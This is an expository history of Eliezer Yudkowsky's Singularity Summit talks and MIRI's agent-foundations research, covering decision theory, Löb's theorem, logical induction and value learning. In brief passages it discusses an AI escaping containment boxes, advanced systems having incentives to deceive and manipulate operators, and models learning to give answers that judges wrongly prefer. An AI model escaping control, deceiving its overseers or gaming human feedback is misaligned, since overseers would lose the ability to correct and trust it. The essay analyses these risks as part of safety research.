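Straight after the talk, Yudkowsky joined Thiel and the ageing researcher Aubrey de Grey on a panel. Michael Vassar of SIAI moderated, and asked when each of them had realised that he wanted to change the world. According to The New Atlantis, Yudkowsky said that once he saw there was a problem, "it never occurred to me not to save the world", and shrugged with his arms in the air. A few people laughed and clapped. Schulman thought the audience was uncomfortable with Yudkowsky.

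Vassar also asked what they would work on if not the Singularity. Yudkowsky chose human rationality, which fits the talk he had just given, but added that people should work on what needs doing, regardless of what they enjoy or are good at. De Grey chose existential risks other than ageing. Thiel chose competition, which he thought could be very good but could also crush people.

The panel disagreed about how to persuade the public. De Grey favoured embarrassing people so that they notice how wrong they are about ageing. Thiel preferred to explain his points patiently, because people may have deep-seated reasons for their beliefs. Schulman doesn't report Yudkowsky's view, though he complained that Yudkowsky kept inventing foolish opponents to put down. Khan enjoyed the panel more and thought it was Thiel who seemed out of place.

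### Simplified humanism

Yudkowsky's talk in San Francisco the next year had a more cheerful title, *Simplified humanism and positive futurism*. *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up* (2010), a forum post, links to a video of the talk, and a viewer complained that the camera wobbled. The talk is missing from the 2011 forum index even though it was recorded, perhaps because the video had gone offline by then.

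Yudkowsky had already used the phrase "simplified humanism" in a 2007 essay, *Transhumanism as Simplified Humanism*. The essay explains the first half of the talk's title, though he may have argued differently in the talk. Transhumanists think people should use technology to overcome limits such as ageing and disease. Yudkowsky starts from cases that nobody disputes, such as pulling a child off a railway track or curing a 45-year-old man of a debilitating illness. He argues that most people agree that life is good and death is bad, but make an exception for great age, when they no longer think a longer life is good. Transhumanists drop this exception, which makes their view simpler than ordinary humanism.

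The obvious weakness is that simplicity may not be a virtue in ethics. Scientists have good reasons to prefer a simple theory, but Yudkowsky himself assumes in his work on Friendly AI that human values are complicated and that a machine with a simple goal would miss most of them. An opponent can also defend the exception, for example by arguing that if nobody died of old age, the same people might hold on to power for centuries.

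Yudkowsky could answer that human values can be complicated without containing this exception, and that someone who believes in it should be able to say at what age it starts and why. Term limits would deal with the problem of power more directly. If people already lived to 300, hardly anyone would suggest killing them at 80 to improve politics.

### Paper clips and zero risk

In July 2010, a few weeks before the summit, Michael Anissimov interviewed Yudkowsky for *h+* magazine. The interview's title combined the talk's name with a second topic, "How to Prevent the Universe From Being Turned Into Paper Clips". Anissimov asked what Yudkowsky would speak about, but most of his questions were about rationality, decision theory and Friendly AI, so the interview is a poor guide to the talk. Kevin (2010) posted the questions on LessWrong as *Simplified Humanism, Positive Futurism*, and readers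 there discussed the answers.

The paper clips refer to a thought experiment about an AI whose only goal is to make as many of them as possible. One reader, posting in character as such an AI, said it would hate to become a "horrible robot" that didn't truly care about paper clips. Yudkowsky objected that a real one wouldn't talk like that. It would take whichever action led to the most expected paper clips, and he told readers to think of it as "a ghostless device". Its calculations wouldn't include human welfare unless someone had added it.

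Another reader applied the 2009 theme to Yudkowsky's own project. Friendly AI aims to bring the danger from AI close to zero by mathematical proof, which reminded the reader of zero-risk bias, the tendency to prefer eliminating a small risk over making a larger cut in a big one. For example, eliminating a 1 per cent chance of disaster feels satisfying, but cutting a 30 per cent chance to 20 per cent prevents ten times as much expected harm. The reader suggested also working on ways to contain an AI.

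Someone answered that the stakes justified getting very close to zero, and that containment was almost worthless because a machine able to outwit people could escape from any box they designed. The first reader then withdrew the suggestion for a different reason. Published advice on containment might convince more teams that they could build a powerful AI safely, which would raise the total risk if the teams were overconfident. Both sides were guessing at the probabilities, but it is still useful to ask how much more risk people will take because of any safety measure.

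### The 2010 panel and DeepMind

Yudkowsky also sat on a 2010 panel called *Narrow and General Intelligence*, with John Tooby, Ben Goertzel and Shane Legg. Tooby, an evolutionary psychologist, saw the human mind as a collection of specialised mechanisms that evolved to solve particular problems. In his own talk, he asked whether discovering the design principles of natural intelligence could lead to breakthroughs in AI. Legg and Marcus Hutter, by contrast, had defined intelligence as the ability to do well across all computable tasks, with simpler tasks counting for more. Legg spoke at the summit on "Universal measures of intelligence".

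Demis Hassabis gave a talk at the same summit on combining neuroscience with machine learning to build general AI. In *(Some) Singularity Summit 2010 videos now up*, one viewer called it the best of the videos. Later that year Hassabis and Legg founded DeepMind with Mustafa Suleyman, and Thiel became one of its early investors.

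## The 2011 talk on open problems in Friendly AI

Yudkowsky's last talk at the summits, in New York in October 2011, was his most technical. *Open problems in friendly artificial intelligence* listed mathematical questions that he thought researchers should answer before anyone built a very powerful AI. Luke Muehlhauser, then on SIAI's staff, posted the list on LessWrong and added the slides after a reader complained that the video was blurry. Readers quoted several items to argue with them. Comments on the video show that the talk also covered the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game in which two players each choose whether to cooperate.

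His main claim was that Friendly AI mostly requires a rigorous understanding of general AI. Only one of the items readers quoted concerns human values, and the others concern how any reasoning machine should form beliefs and make choices. This emphasis makes sense if the builders want to know in advance what a machine will do. A good goal is little use in a machine whose beliefs go wrong in unfamiliar situations, or that loses the goal when it rewrites itself.

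A better theory of reasoning also helps people who build a powerful AI without caring about its goals. Muehlhauser admitted this in *So You Want to Save the World* (2011), a longer list of problems. He thought most of the work on safe designs would bring both friendly and unfriendly AI closer, and would make unfriendly AI in particular easier to build. But he saw no way to build friendly AI without that work.

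### A predictor inside the world

The first problem concerns Solomonoff induction, an ideal method of prediction that Ray Solomonoff published in 1964. The method treats every computer program as a possible explanation of the data. A program n bits long starts with weight 2⁻ⁿ, so each extra bit halves the starting weight. The method discards programs whose output doesn't match the data and uses the weights of the rest to calculate probabilities for the next observation. No computer can do this exactly, because there are infinitely many programs and no general way to tell which of them will ever produce more output.

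Yudkowsky wanted to extend Solomonoff induction to higher-order logic. The method uses only programs as explanations, so it can't explain a world whose laws no program can compute. Suppose physicists found a box that could tell whether any given program would eventually stop. Alan Turing proved that no program can do this. Solomonoff induction could find programs that match the box's answers so far, but none that would match all of them. Second-order logic, which allows statements about all sets of numbers, can describe such a box. One reader dismissed the item on "hypercomputation", computing beyond what any ordinary computer can do, as icing on the cake. He had a point about priorities, since nobody has found such a box.

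The other extension matters more. It is to anthropic reasoning, which concerns what observers should conclude from their own existence and position. A program that describes a whole universe must also specify whose observations to print. If the universe contains a million observers with the same data, pointing to one of them takes about 20 bits, since 2²⁰ is roughly a million. Compared with an equally simple universe that has one observer, the large universe is about a million times less probable if we count one pointer, and equally probable if we count all million. Someone who thinks a universe with more observers is more likely to contain *them* would favour the large one by a million to one. The axioms of probability don't determine which answer is right, which is why the list included the statement that "ideal rational agents still seem to need anthropic assumptions".

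A critic replied that agents just maximise utility, so anthropic questions need no separate answer. As stated, this doesn't work, because expected utility is a sum of utilities multiplied by probabilities, and the anthropic assumption determines some of those probabilities. A better version of the objection comes from the philosopher Stuart Armstrong, who argued in 2011 that many anthropic puzzles disappear once one specifies what an agent cares about and which copies of it will decide alike. That approach still needs a theory of which copies will decide alike.

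Solomonoff induction also doesn't model the machine running it as part of the world. It predicts a stream of inputs as if from outside, and none of its explanations include someone taking the processor apart and stopping the inputs. Muehlhauser's later version of the list therefore includes the problem of finding a "non-Cartesian" form of Solomonoff induction. The term refers to Descartes, who separated mind from matter.

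### Uncertainty about mathematics

Another open problem was to find a theory of logical uncertainty for agents with limited time. For example, nobody knows the 10¹⁰⁰th decimal digit of π, so a sensible probability that it is a seven is one in ten. The usual axioms of probability don't allow this, because they give every logical truth probability 1 and every logical falsehood probability 0. They only suit an agent that has already worked out all the consequences of what it knows. An AI with limited time faces the same kind of question when it checks whether a new version of its own code has a bug.

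The same critic called this a sub-problem of maximising utility, though he granted that breaking a problem down is valuable. He was right that it is a sub-problem, but calculating expected utility for a decision that depends on an unproved statement first requires a probability for that statement.

Yudkowsky also wanted to "better formalize hybrid of causal and mathematical inference". If two calculators of the same design, one on Earth and one on Mars, are about to multiply 347 by 86, someone who has not worked out the answer is uncertain about both displays. Once the one on Earth shows 29,842, they know what the other will show. Neither calculator affects the other, and the connection remains even if the person knows exactly how both were built, as long as they have not worked out the answer. An ordinary causal diagram, with arrows from physical causes to physical effects, therefore leaves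 out the mathematical fact that determines both displays.

The critic doubted that this problem needed much work, because inductive inference is general and causal inference is one use of it. But the problem is more about choices than about predicting the displays. A machine deciding what to do has to work out what would follow if its own program gave one answer or the other.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma against a copy

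In this version of the game, an agent plays against an exact copy of itself. They can't communicate, and each wants only its own points. The first number in each cell is the agent's score:

| | Copy cooperates | Copy defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Agent defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Under causal decision theory, a standard account of rational choice, an agent considers only what its action would cause. The agent's move does not cause the copy's move, so the copy cooperates with some probability p whatever the agent does. Cooperating then earns 3p points on average, and defecting earns 5p + (1 − p) = 1 + 4p. Defecting is better by 1 + p for every value of p, so the agent defects. The copy reasons the same way and also defects, so each gets 1 point, although each would have gotten 3 if both had cooperated.

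One commenter on the video argued that an ordinary utility maximiser would already cooperate. It would calculate its utility conditional on each choice and get 3 for cooperating and 1 for defecting, because its copy always makes the same choice. The arithmetic is right, but this is evidential decision theory, which is only one of the standard theories and gives wrong answers in other problems.

In one hypothetical case, a gene causes both a taste for smoking and cancer, and smoking itself is harmless. Smoking has a value of 1 and cancer a value of −100. If 80 per cent of smokers and 20 per cent of non-smokers get cancer, the evidential theory's conditional calculation gives −79 for smoking and −20 for abstaining, so the agent abstains. But abstaining doesn't change whether the agent has the gene, so the agent only loses the pleasure of smoking. Defenders of the evidential theory reply that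 an agent who notices its own craving already has the evidence about its genes, so its choice adds no further evidence. This reply works in some versions of the case, but it depends on how well agents know themselves.

Yudkowsky wanted a theory that gets both cases right. In the timeless decision theory he had proposed in 2010, an agent considers what would follow if its calculation had a particular result. The copy carries out the same calculation, so both cooperate or both defect, and the agent does better by cooperating, getting 3 instead of 1. The gene doesn't depend on the calculation, so the agent smokes. Gary Drescher had defended a similar kind of cooperation at the 2009 summit, in a talk that MIRI lists as *Choice machines, causality, and cooperation*.

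A defender of causal decision theory can say that the game rewards irrational players and that a rational agent must accept the loss. This position is respectable for a person who will never meet a copy, but less stable for an AI that can rewrite itself. If the AI expects someone to copy it tomorrow, rewriting itself today to cooperate with its copies would *cause* a better result, so by causal decision theory, it should make the change.

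### Löb's theorem

*So You Want to Save the World* credits Yudkowsky with the argument that existing decision theories run into problems with Löb's theorem when an agent considers changing how it makes decisions. It cites a 2011 work of his, which may or may not be the summit talk.

Let T be a system of formal proof that includes ordinary arithmetic, and let □P mean "T proves P". In 1955 the logician Martin Löb showed:

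If T proves □P → P, then T proves P.

The statement □P → P means that if T proves P, then P is true. By Löb's theorem, T can prove this statement only when it already proves P, even though the statement seems harmless for every P. For example, if T proved that it would never wrongly prove 0 = 1, it would also prove 0 = 1. This special case is Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, that a consistent system of this kind can't prove its own consistency.

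Now suppose an AI takes an action only after proving in T that the action is safe, and considers building a successor that follows the same rule. It can't check each of the successor's future actions, since the point of a smarter successor is that it will find actions the first machine did not think of. It needs a general guarantee that whenever the successor proves an action safe, the action is safe. This is □P → P again, for many statements P that the first machine has not proved, so by Löb's theorem it can't have the guarantee. The first machine could give the successor a weaker system whose reliability T can prove, but then each generation would have to use a weaker system than the last, and after enough generations little of T's strength would be left.

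People trust mathematicians who use the same methods they do, so this setup may leave out some sensible form of trust. The theorem rules out one natural design, and only for agents that require proof.

Löb's theorem also causes trouble in simpler decisions. Commenters on *So You Want to Save the World* discussed the "5-and-10 problem", in which an agent must choose between $5 and $10. Suppose the agent takes the $5 if it finds a proof that "If I take the $5 I get $5, and if I take the $10 I get nothing." Finding a proof would make this sentence true, because the agent would get $5 and not take the $10, and in logic an "if" statement is true whenever its first part is false. This reasoning can be carried out in T, so T proves that if the sentence is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, the sentence is therefore provable, and the agent takes the $5. When someone asked whether avoiding Löb's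 theorem would solve the problem, the answer was "Very likely yes," but the person answering implied that they did not know how to avoid it.

### Values from human decisions

The open problem about people was how to derive a utility function from a psychologically realistic model of how a human decides. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown in the 1940s that an agent whose preferences meet a few conditions behaves as if it maximised the expected value of some utility function. People often violate these conditions. For example, no utility function fits someone who prefers tea to coffee, coffee to juice and juice to tea, because the utility of tea would have to be higher than itself.

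The critic pointed out that economists already use revealed preference theory to infer preferences from choices. He thought it "rather trivial" to get some utility function from observations, and that the hard part was compressing the results. Getting some utility function is indeed trivial, because any behaviour maximises a function that assigns 1 to whatever the person did and 0 to everything else. But such a function doesn't help, since a machine that served it would buy cigarettes for a man who was trying to give up smoking.

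Looking for the simplest explanation of someone's behaviour doesn't solve the problem either. In 2018, Armstrong and Sören Mindermann showed that such an explanation need not separate what the person wants from the mistakes they make. A description of a perfectly rational person who wanted to do everything they did can be about as simple as a description of a fallible person with ordinary wants. To tell them apart, we have to assume something about what counts as a mistake, which is why Yudkowsky asked for a model of the decision process and not just a record of choices. Muehlhauser added that economists had extracted preferences only over a narrow range. He suggested that people might need to reason about their values for a very long time, perhaps as fast simulations of their own brains, but worried that work on such simulations would produce a dangerous brain-like AI first.

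### From a list to a research agenda

Muehlhauser had wanted SIAI to write a technical document on these problems since he arrived as an intern in April 2011. That December, as the new executive director, he answered questions in *Video Q&A with Singularity Institute Executive Director* (lukeprog, 2011). A commenter asked where the progress was, and argued that if SIAI published nothing rigorous, outsiders would think it lacked rigour and might be right. Muehlhauser replied, "I couldn't agree more," and added that nobody had even summarised the basics clearly.

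Others thought SIAI was stuck because it needed published results to attract researchers but considered some of its results too dangerous to publish. Muehlhauser answered that quite a lot of the work could be public. In 2012, he set out a plan in *Proposal for "Open Problems in Friendly AI"*. Yudkowsky would first spend a month writing posts about the problems, and then a team of about ten would put them into academic form. Muehlhauser estimated that this would take two months of Yudkowsky's time, 150 hours of his own and $40,000. He still wanted much of the agenda kept secret, for the same reasons one might hide the DNA sequence of an artificial supervirus.

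One commenter thought the plan would increase the danger it was meant to reduce. He argued that a catastrophic AI would need a mathematical definition of a real-world goal, and that existing approaches were safe because they lacked one. Like Muehlhauser's worry about safe designs, his argument was about who would use the results first.

The descriptions took longer than a month. In Open Philanthropy's *Conversation about MIRI strategy* (2013), Yudkowsky said he still had to write up the open problems. He put technical work first partly because he thought no one else would do it. He also expected it to answer strategic questions that philosophy could not, such as how many of the possible AI designs close to a friendly one are worse than the paper-clip maker. And he hoped it would attract the cleverest people, who seemed to prefer mathematics to strategy.

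The fullest public version was Nate Soares and Benja Fallenstein's 2014 *MIRI Technical Research Agenda*, which MIRI later retitled with the phrase "Agent Foundations". Its goal is agents that behave as intended even in situations their programmers never imagined, and it includes most of the 2011 problems: prediction by a machine that is part of the world, decision theory, logical uncertainty, and trust in a successor. It also covers how to ensure that people can correct their own mistakes, which was not among the items readers quoted in 2011. Soares and Fallenstein expected smarter-than-human systems to have incentives by default to deceive and manipulate their operators, and wanted designs that would remove those incentives.

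### Later results

The first clear success was with the Prisoner's Dilemma. Yudkowsky promised a formal version of Douglas Hofstadter's "superrationality", the idea that ideally rational players cooperate because their choices are logically connected, in the abstract of a 2013 talk, *Cambridge Meetup talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*. MIRI's researchers and their collaborators studied programs that can read each other's code. One such program, FairBot, cooperates if it can prove that its opponent will cooperate with it.

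Löb's theorem implies that two FairBots cooperate with each other, even though each cooperates only if it can prove that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, each would find it and cooperate. So "if it is provable that both cooperate, then both cooperate" is itself provable, and by the theorem, so is "both cooperate". The two programs need not be exact copies, and FairBot never cooperates with a defector as long as its proof system is sound. The result requires players that can read each other's code and search for long proofs, which few real opponents can do.

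*Logical Induction*, a 2016 paper by Scott Garrabrant and four colleagues at MIRI, made the most progress on logical uncertainty. It treats probabilities as prices in a market where traders buy and sell shares that pay $1 if a mathematical statement turns out to be true. Its algorithm sets prices so that no efficient trading program can make unlimited profit while risking a limited amount. The prices must therefore eventually reflect any pattern of true and false statements that such a program can detect. For digits of π that are too hard to calculate in time, for example, the price of "this digit is a seven" can settle near 10 cents. The algorithm also comes to trust its own future probabilities approximately, without the exact guarantee that Löb's theorem rules out. But the guarantees hold only in the long run, with no useful limit on how long that is, and the algorithm is far too slow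 to use.

Decision theory advanced less. In 2017, Yudkowsky and Soares proposed functional decision theory, a successor to timeless decision theory under which an agent also cooperates with its copies. The agent must consider what would happen if its program gave an answer that it doesn't in fact give. That amounts to supposing that a mathematical falsehood is true, and they had no general account of how to do it. In 2019, the philosopher William MacAskill raised a deeper objection, arguing that there may be no fact about which function a physical object computes. If the Martian calculator used different symbols, whether it was doing the same sum would depend on how someone read the display. This difficulty arises for a human and an AI that reason in roughly similar ways, though not for exact copies.

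In 2015, Fallenstein and others at MIRI defined a variant of Solomonoff induction for agents that are part of the world they predict. It lets equally powerful agents reason about each other without an infinite regress, but it relies on an idealised device that no computer can fully imitate.

AI developers have taken a different approach to human values. They train a model on people's judgements of which of two answers is better, then reward it for answers that people would probably prefer. This doesn't require a psychological theory of the judges, and it works well enough for widely used chatbots. But it doesn't answer Yudkowsky's question, because judges sometimes prefer the worse answer, and a model can learn to give it.

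### MIRI's change of strategy

Stanford's Symbolic Systems Program, which had hosted the first summit, invited Yudkowsky to speak again in May 2016. By then he spoke of AI "alignment" rather than Friendly AI, and he used a smaller example. In *The AI Alignment Problem*, Yudkowsky (2016) asked whether someone who could specify an arbitrarily powerful agent's preferences could get it to "safely move one strawberry onto a plate". The task does not involve deep questions of human value, so if it is hard, most of the difficulty lies in directing a powerful machine at all. This is close to his main claim in 2011.

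In 2017, MIRI began a new line of research, and from 2018 it kept most of its results private. At the end of 2020, Soares wrote that the effort had largely failed, because neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope in it to keep it as their main focus. In January 2024, MIRI announced that it would put policy and communication before research. It now thought that alignment was very unlikely to be solved in time, and wanted governments to stop the development of superintelligence by international agreement. MIRI's agent foundations team left that year.

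In a 2023 talk, recorded in *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, Yudkowsky said that he had worked on the problem since 2001, had tried to start the field early to avoid a rush later, and believed he had failed. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), he and Soares argue that engineers grow modern AI systems by training them and do not understand what they have grown. Yudkowsky had claimed that building a safe general AI required a rigorous understanding of it. AI developers have since built very capable systems without solving the 2011 problems, so that understanding was clearly not necessary for building a general AI, but he now gives its absence as a reason to stop.

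Some developers hope that AI will do the missing research itself. Muehlhauser asked in 2011 which problems people must solve and which they could leave to a machine. A machine good at proofs could help a great deal with logical uncertainty or trust in successors, where researchers can check a proof once they agree on what it should prove. But Muehlhauser warned that "defining each problem is part of the problem". A wrong definition of what humans want could pass every formal check, so the people relying on it would need another way to notice the error.
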